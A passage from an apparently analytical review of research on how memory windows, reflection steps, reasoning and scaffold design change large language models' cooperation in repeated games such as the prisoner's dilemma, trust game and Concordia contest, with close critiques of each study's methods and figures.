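The models' cooperation ranking changes between the short and long memory windows in three of the four games. In the traveler's dilemma, Qwen is 64 points more cooperative than Mistral with the short window and 9 points less cooperative with the long one. In the trust game, GPT-OSS-120B leads Mistral by 55 points with the short window and trails it by 27 with the long one. Both reversals are far larger than the spread between seeds. The evidence from the public goods game is weaker. GPT-OSS-120B drops from roughly level with Gemma and Mistral to nearly 50 points below them, but Llama-4-Scout's fall from third place to fifth could be chance, since its three long-window runs have a standard deviation of 24 points.

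In the prisoner's dilemma, five models cooperate 100% of the time at both lengths, followed by Mistral and then GPT-OSS-20B. With no memory, however, Mistral has the highest rate of the seven (81.7%) and GPT-OSS-20B the third highest (47.4%).

In the trust game, lengthening the memory window lowers the average cooperation rate across the seven models from 57.7% to 23.2%, a scaffold main effect of −34.5 points. GPT-OSS-120B's rate falls by 85.4 points, about 51 more than the average, while Qwen's hardly changes. For some models, the model-by-scaffold interaction is therefore at least as large as the main effect, so subtracting a standard amount for memory would not correct a result from one window.

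A comparison made at a single window therefore does not show which of two models is more cooperative.

Stability in one game also does not carry over to another. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma with every memory window of one round or more, but its cooperation rate collapsed in the other three games. Scaffold sensitivity is hard to detect in a game where most players already cooperate all the time.

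### The player's own memory and its partner's

Self-play complicates these figures because lengthening a model's window also lengthens its opponent's. Liu and colleagues therefore paired a copy that saw 2 rounds with a copy that saw 80. In the trust game, the Gemma copy with the short window cooperated 38.0% of the time and the copy with the long window 17.7%. The rate was 51.2% when both copies had short windows and 9.5% when both had long ones. Lengthening only a player's own window thus accounts for most of this fall, and lengthening the partner's window accounts for the rest.

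The split is approximate. Player 1 always had the short window and player 2 the long one, and payoffs in this game depend on the role, so part of the gap between the two copies may come from their roles.

Liu and colleagues also mixed short and long windows in the three-player public goods game and concluded that players with long memories make the others cooperate less. This holds for GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral but not for Llama-4-Scout, whose groups cooperated 82.6% of the time when all three players had short windows, 88.7% with one long window and 90.1% with two.

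### Whether length or content matters

A window of 80 rounds makes the prompt longer and fills it with old defections. To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced most of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. With only the last two rounds genuine, Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rate in the trust game rose from 6.9% to 97.4%, Gemma's from 9.5% to 84.0% and Llama-4-Scout's from 2.2% to 87.9%. The effect was smaller for GPT-OSS-20B (3.4% to 36.3%) and Mistral (34.8% to 45.4%). Once half of the 80 rounds were genuine, most of the gain disappeared.

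This is strong evidence that a long prompt is not enough to cause the collapse. It is weaker evidence that long memory distorts a model's judgement, because the false records remove old grievances and also show a partner with an excellent record of cooperation. Gemma cooperated 51.2% of the time when it saw only two genuine rounds, and the invented history raised its rate well above that. A player that sensibly returns cooperation for cooperation would respond the same way.

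A second version of the test in the traveler's dilemma is better controlled because both of its conditions use invented records. With two genuine rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time when the invented rounds were all cooperative, but only 3.1% of the time when they mixed full cooperation with full defection. Both Llama models cooperated at or near 100% of the time in both conditions.

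A memory window of 80 can produce 7% or 97% cooperation, depending on what happened in the match, which in self-play depends partly on luck in the early rounds. Readers judging a claim about a model therefore can't treat the window size as a full description of the memory setting.

### Removing the reasoning and retraining the model

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a prompt that asked for the action alone, and concluded that explicit reasoning amplifies the memory curse. With 80 rounds visible, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and game, lower in 4 and the same in 7. The largest difference in the study was in the trust game, where Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% with it. That result comes from a table that selects each model's most affected game. Gemma showed the opposite effect in the public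 goods game, cooperating 53.0% of the time with reasoning and 0.0% without it.

A higher cooperation rate at 80 rounds also doesn't mean that memory had a smaller effect. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by 71.5 points between 2 and 80 rounds, both with and without reasoning. The GPT-OSS models generate reasoning before their answers by design, so an instruction not to explain may have removed less reasoning from them than from the other models.

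The no-reasoning results for a window of three also look odd. Gemma contributed 0.0% of the time in the public goods game at the eight other windows but 79.2% at this one, close to its 71.0% with reasoning. Several other models show similar jumps there, so those runs may have used the wrong prompt.

Liu and colleagues counted words in the models' written reasoning and found that cooperative language became rarer as the memory window grew, while defensive language stayed about as common. In their last test, they trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, for Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, cooperation rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game and from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game, which the training did not include.

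The impressive transfer between games does not establish that forward-looking reasoning protects against long memory. About 98% of the reasoning texts in this style ended in cooperation, so the training may just have taught the model to cooperate. The trust game results suggest this. The original Mistral's cooperation fell by only 3 points between the short and long windows in that game, so there was little memory effect to remove, and the trained version cooperated far more even with the short window (92.1% compared with 37.8%). Either way, results from the retrained model are weak evidence of how the original behaves.

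### When no memory gives the most cooperation

In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) placed 100 copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a two-dimensional plane, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours and could move toward or away from them. Each copy had randomly drawn scores for five personality traits. Cooperation fell from 89.9% with no memory to 26.0% when each copy remembered one past encounter per neighbour, 13.9% with two and 7.8% with three.

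This seems to contradict *The Memory Curse*, where cooperation is usually lowest without memory. Much of the conflict probably arises because the two studies use "memory" differently. In the study by Hishiki and colleagues, the prompt always lists whether each neighbour is currently cooperating or defecting, even when the memory length is zero. That setting is thus closer to a one-round window in *The Memory Curse*, and both studies mostly find that cooperation declines as memory increases from there. The decline is much steeper in Hishiki and colleagues' study, though, and the games differ in other ways. In theirs, for example, agents can leave, and the program flips 3% of choices at random, so the record includes defections that no agent chose.

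The memory effect also depended on whether the prompt included personality scores. When Hishiki and colleagues left them out, cooperation fell from 96.2% to 50.9% as memory increased from zero to three past encounters, a drop of 45 points, compared with 82 when the scores were included. Researchers therefore can't assume that a memory effect measured under one persona prompt will be the same size under another. The study covers only one model because its revised version omits a second model's results until the team has validated them.

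### The same history in a different form

Two scaffolds can show a model the same number of rounds but present them differently. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, tested the effect of such differences with a traffic game in which 18 copies of GPT-4o chose routes for 40 rounds. One version has two routes, each of which gets slower as more drivers use it. In equilibrium, the drivers split evenly and each has a cost of 300. The other version adds a free link that creates a third route. A driver never loses by taking the link, whatever the others do, so in equilibrium all 18 take it and each has a cost of 360.

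The scaffold always supplied the whole history, in one of eight forms. Each form gave either the full transcript or a short summary of each round, either past payoffs or past regret (how much more the driver could have earned on the best route), and either everyone's choices or only the driver's own. An average of 4.7 of the 18 drivers took the link when given the transcript, payoffs and everyone's choices, compared with 17.7 when given the summary, regret and only their own choices. Human players in an earlier experiment averaged 14.8.

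A report on GPT-4o could therefore place its play far from equilibrium or almost exactly at it, even with the same weights, rules and number of remembered rounds. No single design choice explains the range. Averaged over the other options, switching from a transcript to a summary moved about 5.4 drivers to the link, showing regret instead of payoffs moved about 5.7, and hiding the other players' choices moved about 4.1.

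Two of these changes alter more than the format. The model also rereads its past reasoning, because the transcript includes its earlier answers. The scaffold calculates regret for the model, so some of the improvement comes from the scaffold. Equilibrium is the worse outcome for the drivers as a group, so one researcher could call the shift toward it more rational and another could call it less cooperative.

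In the version without the link, the average number of drivers per route doesn't show the effect of how the history is represented. It was roughly nine for every form of history, as equilibrium predicts. But with transcripts, most drivers kept crowding onto the same road, and the emptier route carried only about 15% of all drivers in a typical round, compared with about 40% with summaries.

### Deleting part of the record

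In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues altered the memory in the middle of a match. Four models from OpenAI and Google played 20 rounds against a script that always defects. After 14 rounds, cooperation fell by 5.1 points when the scaffold removed the opponent's defections from the record, 4.4 points when it kept only the last three rounds, 7.0 points when it kept only the last seven, and 5.4 points when it left the record unchanged.

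In Monoli and colleagues' experiment, cooperation fell by about as much in the control condition, where nobody touched the record, as it did when the evidence of defection was erased. The differences from the control are less than 2 percentage points, and with 288 decisions per condition after the change, the standard error of each rate is more than 2 points. This contradicts their conclusion that erasing the evidence deepens the collapse of cooperation. The decline is more likely what ordinarily happens in a match against a constant defector.

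The design was very unlikely to reveal an effect of shorter memory windows, because against this opponent the last three rounds give the model the same information as the last fourteen. Half of the runs also had memory switched off, so shortening the window presumably removed nothing. The result is therefore poor evidence either that these models are insensitive to memory or that losing it makes them defect.

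### Asking about every possible history

In a match, a model encounters only the histories that its own play helps to create. To avoid this limitation, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, described each possible outcome of the previous round to a model and asked for its next move, 50 times per outcome. The answers give a complete rule for responding to the previous round. The researchers then did the same for the previous two rounds.

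With one round visible, Claude Sonnet 4 always cooperated after mutual cooperation, but with two visible, it defected after mutual cooperation if the other player had exploited it in the round before that. In an endlessly repeated game, all five models had equilibrium strategies with one round visible. With two, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 still did, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.3-70B did not, so some opponent could earn more against either of them than a copy of that model would.

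Llama-3.3-70B was also among the models in *The Memory Curse* that cooperated in practically every round of the prisoner's dilemma, with any memory window of one round or more. If two copies play each other and neither defects, they don't reach the histories in which the one-round rule and the two-round rule lead to different moves. A cooperation rate of 100% at both windows is therefore compatible with two different strategies, one of which could be exploited by an opponent more willing to defect.

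## How much reflection and explicit reasoning change strategic play

Pal and colleagues reconstructed each model's strategy by asking about one history at a time. Researchers can also ask a model to write out its whole strategy before a match, which makes it easy to add a reflection step between the draft and play. One such step is Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues proposed in 2023. The model writes a draft, lists criticisms of it, and rewrites it to address them. The same weights produce all three outputs, and the model gets no new information about the game or its opponent.

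### Writing a strategy to instruction

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) tested Self-Refine on ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*. They asked each model for strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma under three instructions, or "attitudes": aggressive, cooperative and neutral. The model wrote each strategy in ordinary language, and ChatGPT-4o then turned it into a short Python program. The programs played each other, with no further involvement from a language model, in matches of 1,000 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In a noisy version of the game, the software flipped each move with a probability of 10%.

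Willis and colleagues used three prompts to generate the strategies. The Default prompt described the game and asked for a strategy with the given attitude. The Refine prompt added one round of Self-Refine. The Prose prompt disguised the game as a story, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, and the model made a plan and then translated it into a strategy for the game. Each combination of model, prompt and attitude produced 25 strategies.

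The study used a Moran process, a model of repeated selection in a small population, to see which attitude does best under competition. The population has 12 players, each with one attitude. Every player meets every other player, and before each match it draws a strategy at random from the 25 for its attitude. The program then copies one player, with higher scorers more likely to be copied, and the copy replaces a player picked at random. This repeats until all 12 players have the same attitude.

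If all attitudes scored equally well, each would take over with a probability equal to its initial share. A population that starts with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players would then end up entirely aggressive in 67% of runs. A lower figure means selection worked against the aggressive players.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and raised the number of runs per condition from 100 to 500. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over from that initial majority. The first two rows are from Willis and colleagues.

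| Model | Default | Refine | Prose | Default, noisy | Refine, noisy | Prose, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 66% | 49% | 35% | 59% | 63% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 50% | 41% | 41% | 60% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 59% | 32% | 60% | 62% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 56% | 65% | 61% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 62% | 60% | 63% | 66% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 28% | 46% | 52% | 60% | 66% |

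Without noise, adding Self-Refine raised the rate of aggressive takeovers from 12% to 59% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 22% to 28% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Claude's rate was therefore lower than GPT's with the Default prompt but higher with Self-Refine. The average across the four newer models rose from 23.5% to 51.3%, a scaffold main effect of about 28 points. Claude's increase was 19 points larger than that and GPT's was 22 points smaller, so the model-by-scaffold interaction is not much smaller than the main effect.

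Self-Refine had opposite effects on the two older models. Aggressive takeovers fell from 66% to 49% for ChatGPT-4o and rose from 36% to 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reduced the gap between them from 30 points to one. Willis and colleagues still warn that ChatGPT-4o with Self-Refine carries a significant risk of aggressive takeover, particularly from an aggressive majority. Their figure for that case is 49%, which is lower than without Self-Refine and well below the 67% expected if all attitudes scored equally.

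Noise removes most of the effect. In the noisy game, Claude Sonnet 4.6's takeover rate hardly changes when Self-Refine is added (60% and 62%), and GPT-5.4 Mini's rate is lower than Claude's with both prompts. A researcher who tested only the noisy game would have concluded that reflection makes little difference to Claude.

With 500 runs, the standard error of each figure is about 2 points, so luck in the selection process can't explain the reversal between Claude and GPT. But all 500 runs draw on the same 25 strategies per attitude. Zúñiga Bolívar didn't generate a second set, and limits the conclusions to these strategy libraries. That caution is justified, because an earlier version of the paper used only 7 of the planned 75 refined strategies for Gemini 3.1 Pro and got a different result. With the full set, the most frequent winner from a balanced start changed from neutral to cooperative.

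ChatGPT-4o programmed every strategy in the original study, whereas each provider's own model programmed its strategies in the extension, although Zúñiga Bolívar calls the protocol identical. Some of the differences between the newer models may therefore come from how they coded their strategies. This matters less when comparing two prompts within one model.

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the provider correlates most strongly with the outcome. The table only weakly supports this, because the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone changes by 47 points between prompts, while the four newer models span only 24 points under the Default prompt. Zúñiga Bolívar also suggests that the strategic disposition of Anthropic's models is stable across generations, because the Default prompt led to aggressive takeovers from a balanced start in 4% of runs for the older Claude and 2% for the newer one. However,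 under the same prompt, the rates were 36% and 12% when runs started with an aggressive majority.

### What an aggressive takeover consists of

Reflection made Claude Sonnet 4.6's "aggressive" strategies behave much more like its cooperative ones, so the 59% is not evidence that reflection made Claude more aggressive. The strategies are called aggressive because of the instruction that produced them. With the Default prompt, they averaged 1.00 point per round against each other, which is the score for constant mutual defection. After Self-Refine they averaged 2.43, much closer to the 3 points for mutual cooperation. The gap in cooperation rate between the cooperative and aggressive strategies shrank from 56 percentage points to 16.

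This change explains the takeovers. At the start of a run, an aggressive player meets seven others with the same attitude, and with the Default strategies it earns only 1.00 point per round against each of them. If neutral players score as well as cooperative ones, the published payoffs for the Default strategies imply a 55% chance that the first player copied is aggressive. With the refined strategies the chance is 64%, close to the 67% that equal scores would give. For GPT-5.4 Mini it rises only from 57% to 58%, because its refined aggressive strategies still earn only 1.07 points against each other.

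A takeover by Claude's refined strategies is therefore much less harmful than a takeover by GPT's. If neutral players earn as much among themselves as cooperative players earn against them, adding Self-Refine lowers the average payoff in the final populations from about 2.75 to 2.65 points per round for Claude, and from about 2.52 to 2.21 for GPT-5.4 Mini. Self-Refine affected takeovers far more for Claude than for GPT, but it reduced average payoffs more for GPT.

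Willis and colleagues observed that refined aggressive strategies do better because they cooperate more. With ChatGPT-4o, refinement raised an aggressive strategy's payoff against a cooperative one from 2.09 to 2.57, and the cooperative opponent's payoff from 1.55 to 2.53. The opponent's larger gain explains why aggressive takeovers fell. Before refinement, a player facing an aggressive opponent scored more by being aggressive (1.81) than by cooperating (1.55). Afterwards, cooperating scored more (2.53 against 2.20), so a cooperative minority could more easily spread among aggressive players.

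Each strategy carries out an instruction, so none of these figures shows what a model would do if left to choose. The neutral strategies come closest to a spontaneous choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's neutral strategies earned 2.98 points per round against each other with the Default prompt but 2.50 after Self-Refine, so at least a quarter of the rounds must have included a defection. ChatGPT-4o's neutral strategies hardly changed (2.99 and 2.97). Self-Refine therefore made Claude 3.5 Sonnet's aggressive strategies earn more against each other and its neutral strategies cooperate less.

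### Reasoning before a single choice

In the earliest of these experiments on spontaneous choices, reasoning sharply reduced cooperation. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested GPT-4o in a single-round, four-player public goods game. Each player has 100 points and either keeps them all or contributes them all. Contributions are doubled and split equally among the four players, so a contributor gets back only 50 of their own 100 points. The prompt sets no goal and describes everything else, including the preferable strategy, as uncertain.

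GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when asked for an immediate choice. Li and Shirado also tested chain-of-thought prompting, which makes a model write out intermediate steps before its answer. With 15 steps, GPT-4o contributed in 33% of trials. In a separate test, they showed the model its first answer and asked it to reflect, consider the outcomes and respond again. They report that this reflection step reduced cooperation by 57.7%. This must be a relative reduction, to a rate of about 41%, because a fall of 57.7 percentage points isn't possible with 100 trials.

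Besides giving the model another chance to think, the reflection prompt directs its attention to outcomes, and asking it to answer again may suggest that its first answer was wrong. Li and Shirado didn't include a control that repeats the question without asking for reflection. In the chain-of-thought test, GPT-4o generated its own steps, and in the example they describe, the last step is to "ensure self-interest", a goal that isn't in the game's instructions. Contributing was always option A, but a preference for that letter can't explain the 96% contribution rate, because GPT-4o chose option A in only 13% of trials in another of their games, where it meant paying to punish a partner who had given nothing.

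Li and Shirado also compared reasoning models with models from the same companies that don't reason explicitly. They used the public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma, and a dictator game, in which one player decides how many of 100 points to give to a partner who has none.

| Comparison | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Points given as dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 49.6 → 42.0 |
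| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47.3 → 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 48.8 → 27.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41.0 → 32.1 |

Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning reduces cooperation in every model family. In the first three rows, however, the models compared differ in their weights as well as their reasoning. Li and Shirado assume that models from one family share training data and algorithms, but o1 had further training that GPT-4o did not. Only the last row compares one model under two settings, and there cooperation falls by 4 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 6 in the public goods game. The evidence that a reasoning setting can turn a cooperative model into a selfish one therefore comes mainly from the prompting experiments with GPT-4o.

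One player's reasoning can also change another's measured cooperation. When Li and Shirado put two copies of GPT-4o and two of o1 in a group for ten rounds, GPT-4o initially contributed 95% of the time and o1 20%. o1 then contributed more and GPT-4o less, and cooperation in the group settled below 50%. GPT-4o's cooperation score in such a group therefore depends partly on its partners.

### When models defect either way

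More recent models often defect even with little or no reasoning, so more reasoning can't make them less cooperative. Tewolde and colleagues tested six systems in single-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and a trust game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 used a low level of reasoning, and Gemini 3 Flash was tested both with and without reasoning. The other two systems were GPT-4o and a small Qwen model. All the recent models almost always defected, including Qwen and Gemini without reasoning. In Tewolde's later summary, *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, GPT-4o is the only one that sometimes cooperates.

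This result contradicts any general rule that models cooperate until they are made to reason. It doesn't show that reasoning has no effect, because the cooperation rate was already zero and couldn't fall further. The prompt may also have caused the zero rate, since Tewolde and colleagues told every player to maximise its own points, whereas Li and Shirado set no goal.

GPT-4o's results show how much such differences between scaffolds may matter. Li and Shirado found that it contributed 96% of the time when it answered at once. Tewolde and colleagues had it reason before choosing and told it to maximise its own score, and it contributed only about 20% of the time. The first game had four players and the second had three, but in both a contributor gets back half of what it puts in. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o reason without giving it a goal, it contributed 33% of the time. This suggests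 that reasoning could account for much of the gap, though the two studies' prompts differ in too many ways to say exactly how much.

Tewolde and colleagues speculate that recent models defect without reasoning because their developers trained them on other models' written reasoning. If so, switching off reasoning removes the written steps but not the effect of that training on the weights. Comparing one model's play with reasoning on and off would then understate how much reasoning has changed it.

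In the same experiment, Tewolde and colleagues added arrangements that make cooperation rational, such as repeating the game or letting players sign contracts about payments, so scores could move in either direction. They scaled payoffs so that 0 stands for universal defection and 1 for universal cooperation. In repeated games, Gemini scored 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without. It scored 0.87 with reasoning and 0.85 without when players could delegate their moves to a mediator, and 1.06 with reasoning and 1.14 without when they could sign contracts. The first two differences are small compared with the reported uncertainty. The 0.08 difference with contracts is slightly larger than the uncertainty of about 0.06 reported for either score. Because payoffs also depend on the other players, similar scores don't prove that the two versions made the same choices. Each match-up also had only three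 repetitions.

### A planner and an evaluator

Reflection can also take place during a match. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) built a reflection loop around three open models: Qwen3 14B, Phi-4 Reasoning and Cogito 14B. Every five rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the model drafts a long-term plan, criticises it and suggests improvements in a separate evaluator call, and then writes a new version. The latest plan goes into the model's prompt for each move until the next revision.

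Six copies of a model played in each tournament. In one version, they played as individuals. In another, they formed two teams of three and played only members of the other team. In the combined version, they also played their own teammates. The table shows the average cooperation rates.

| Model | Individuals | Rival teams | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
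| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Tonini and Galke conclude that combining repeated play with competition between teams increases cooperation in Qwen and Phi. But the instructions also changed. Individuals had to seek the highest personal score, rival teams had to seek the highest group score, and players in the combined version had to seek both. This change in goals could account for part of Phi's rise in cooperation from 13% to 43%.

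The planning loop ran in every tournament, so the rates in the table describe three systems that include the loop and can't show whether it raised or lowered cooperation. Tonini and Galke acknowledge that they did not test the loop extensively and that the frequency of planning needs testing. Removing the loop would also remove memory, so it would not isolate the effect of reflection. The planner and evaluator receive the history of all past matches, but the call that chooses the move receives only the most recent match, so information about earlier matches reaches it only through the plan. A proper test would need a version that passes on the same history without any criticism or planning.

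### Three explanations for the changes

One explanation is that reasoning helps a model calculate payoffs. In a single-round dilemma, a player who cares only about its own score does best by defecting, so more accurate calculation should reduce cooperation, as it seems to have done with GPT-4o. In a repeated game, more accurate calculation can favour cooperation. This fits the refined aggressive strategies, which earn more by cooperating more. It also fits Tewolde and colleagues' finding that when the rules rewarded cooperation, models most often justified their decisions by their own payoff and by equilibrium reasoning.

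Better calculation can't explain the difference in the dictator game, where a player loses every point it gives away, so there is nothing to calculate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 41.0 points with thinking off and 32.1 with it on. Better calculation also doesn't easily explain why the older Claude's neutral strategies earned less against each other after Self-Refine.

A more self-interested frame better explains the dictator game. When the prompt sets no goal, a model that writes out its reasoning has to choose one, and it may choose to maximise its own score. The step about self-interest in GPT-4o's chain of thought is a direct example. This explanation also predicts that reasoning will have a smaller effect when the prompt already tells the model to maximise its own points. Gemini's results are consistent with this, although its cooperation in the single-round games was already at zero and could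 not fall further.

Still, selfishness doesn't explain all of Li and Shirado's results. In their ultimatum game, a player states the smallest share of 100 points it would accept from a partner, knowing that both get nothing if it rejects an offer. A selfish player should accept any positive amount, but DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model, demanded 21.9 points on average, compared with 10.0 for DeepSeek-V3. The two models have different weights, so this is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, but it counts against a general drift towards selfishness in reasoning models.

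According to the third explanation, reflection makes a model better at carrying out its instructions. If that meant following them more faithfully, Self-Refine should have widened the gap in cooperation rates between the aggressive and cooperative strategies. Instead, the gap narrowed in all four newer models, from 56 to 16 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 63 to 47 in GPT-5.4 Mini. The refined aggressive strategies did earn more on average, so the models seem to have become better at scoring but worse at being aggressive, which is closer to the first explanation than to the third.

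No single explanation covers every result, and the direction of the effect varies between models, as it did when Liu and colleagues removed written reasoning in *The Memory Curse*. A public goods game in which the prompt asks each player to maximise the group's total would help to separate the explanations. Reasoning should raise contributions in that game if it improves calculation or execution, and lower them if it shifts models towards self-interest. Li and Shirado's prompts set no goal, and those of Tewolde and colleagues made the player's own score the only goal, so neither experiment can show which would happen.

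## Tools and whole scaffolds compared on the same model

Designers usually choose a scaffold's memory window and reflection steps together with its prompts, tools and calculation routines. The 2024 Concordia contest compared complete scaffolds that all 25 teams wrote for the same Gemma 2 model, with its weights fixed.

### The Concordia contest

The organisers wrote five types of scenario. Merchants haggle over the price of fruit. Workers choose each day between striking, which raises everyone's wages if enough join in, and earning a day's pay. Elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders. Friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one, and contestants on a reality show talk before playing small games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The teams could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers ranked them on 14 new ones.

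In some scenarios, most of the characters ran on the team's scaffold and the rest were background characters designed by the organisers. In others, the team's agent was in the minority. Smith and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 was the lowest possible result in a scenario and 1 was the highest. The average agent scored 0.426. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, called the rational agent, and most did about as well or significantly worse.

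The organisers also rated the entries with Elo, the chess rating system. The ratings ran from 1588 to 1412, with the baseline at 1477. By the standard Elo formula, the top entry should beat the bottom one about 73% of the time and the baseline about 65% of the time.

Every system used the same weights, so these differences must come from the scaffolds or from chance. They don't show how much scaffolds vary in general. All the teams pursued the same score, watched the same public leaderboard and had the same limit on model calls, so their scaffolds were probably more alike than those of 25 unrelated products. Several teams also reported that their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, which suggests the teams had fitted their designs to those scenarios.

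The ranking of the scaffolds also depended on their partners. After the main evaluation, the five leading entries and the baseline played each other. The leader, MegaMind, which picks one of several "expert" personalities to suit its opponents, fell to last place with a rating of 1433, below the baseline, though three other ranking methods put it fourth of the six. An entry that looks for common ground while considering its own expected profit rose from fourth place to first.

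### Why a high score is not a cooperative disposition

Smith and colleagues' score is in theory the share of players who end up cooperating with each other, but the contest ranked agents by their own returns, in situations that the organisers had designed so that cooperating would usually bring higher returns. To do well, an agent therefore needed skill as well as willingness to cooperate. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was also the main ability that separated the best entries from the baseline. A worker who wants to strike but can't persuade others scores badly, and so does one who never wanted to strike and stays at work while the strike fails.

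An agent can also score highly without goodwill. One team described its strategy as adversarial. Its agent repeated opponents' statements in altered form to manipulate their reasoning. The organisers also included some opponents with whom cooperation was a mistake, to test whether agents could protect themselves.

Some of the cooperation came directly from instructions in the scaffold. One entry tried to detect copies of itself and cooperate with them. When most of the other characters are copies, such an agent may look very cooperative, but crediting this to Gemma would be wrong. Another entry calculated the value of each action in Python and combined the result with the model's written reasoning. It finished eighth, well above the baseline, but the contest did not include a version without the calculation, so the entry's rank does not show how much the calculation helped.

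### Removing one component at a time

Removing parts from a single scaffold shows more clearly what each part does. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, did this with ALEM, a survival game in which three agents explore, mine, build and fight. Some tasks require two or three agents to act at the same moment, while others require one agent to finish a job soon after another starts it.

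The standard scaffold lets agents send messages and keep a scratchpad, a private note that appears in the agent's later prompts. The table shows results on the hardest setting for teams of three copies of either Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro or its smaller Gemma 4 31B. Each figure is a percentage of the maximum reward for joint tasks ("coordination") or ordinary ones ("base").

| Scaffold | Gemini, coordination | Gemma, coordination | Gemini, base | Gemma, base |
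|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 17.5 | 8.8 | 13.8 | 7.3 |
| No messages | 5.3 | 3.8 | 11.6 | 8.3 |
| No scratchpad | 13.1 | 8.6 | 13.6 | 8.6 |
| Reduced reasoning | 9.7 | 5.5 | 10.3 | 4.6 |

Removing messages harmed coordination most in both models. Whether this counts as a change of scaffold is debatable, because players who can talk are arguably playing a different game from players who can't, just as a prisoner's dilemma with discussion beforehand differs from one without.

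The scratchpad is more clearly part of the scaffold. Removing it lowered Gemini's coordination score by 4.4 points and Gemma's by only 0.2. Tessera and colleagues found an ordered plan in 68.7% of Gemini's notes but in only 32.5% of Gemma's, which mostly repeated information that the next prompt would contain. This could plausibly explain the different effects, but Gemini played only ten games per setting, so some of its drop could be chance. The test also removed only part of the memory, because every prompt still included the last eight observations and actions.

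The size of a model-by-scaffold interaction can depend on whether it is measured in points or proportions. Removing messages lowered Gemini by 12.2 points and Gemma by 5.0, but Gemini started higher, so the proportional falls were closer, at 70% and 57%. The difference between the models is more robust for the scratchpad, where the proportional falls were 25% and 2%.

Gemini stayed ahead of Gemma on coordination in all four versions, although its lead shrank from 8.7 points to 1.5 without messages. An interaction can therefore change the size of a difference between models without reversing it.

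Like the Concordia scores, these figures measure success, which can differ from willingness to cooperate. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 traded with its teammates more often than Gemini did (48.9 trades per evaluation compared with 29.3), but its coordination score on the hardest setting was only 4.2%, far below Gemini's.

### GPT-5.5 in two scaffolds

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can work out an opponent's strategy. The model watches a hidden program play one of five games, such as poker, and can write opponents to test the program's reactions. It then writes a program meant to make the same moves. The error ranges from 0, when the moves always match, to 1.

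With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at low reasoning effort, the average error was 0.15 in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line, and 0.12 in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding scaffold. Raising the reasoning effort in Codex reduced the error to 0.08. Crediting the scaffold with the whole drop from 0.15 to 0.08 would overstate its effect by more than a factor of two.

Rahmani and colleagues conclude that the two effects are similar in size and add together. Their design can't show that the effects add, because they did not report results for high effort in mini-SWE-agent, where it might have helped much more or hardly at all.

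Most of the improvement from Codex comes from one game, RobotRumble, where the error fell from 0.17 to 0.09. With 15 hidden programs per game and one run on each, that difference is only about twice its standard error. In another game, RoboCode, GPT-5.5 did slightly worse in Codex.

### Giving a model information about its opponent

A second experiment in *RevengeBench* bears more directly on how tools affect strategic play. Five models each tried to write a program to beat a fixed opponent. Some attempts began with only the rules of the game, some with the first experiment's reconstruction of the opponent's program, and some with the real program. A scaffold could supply the reconstruction as a file produced by an earlier analysis.

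All five models won least often with only the rules, more often with a reconstruction of the opponent's program, and most often with the real program. Even an imperfect reconstruction therefore helped them exploit the opponent. Because each contest had a winner and a loser, the higher win rates are evidence of greater ability to exploit an opponent, but little evidence of whether a model would choose to exploit a partner.

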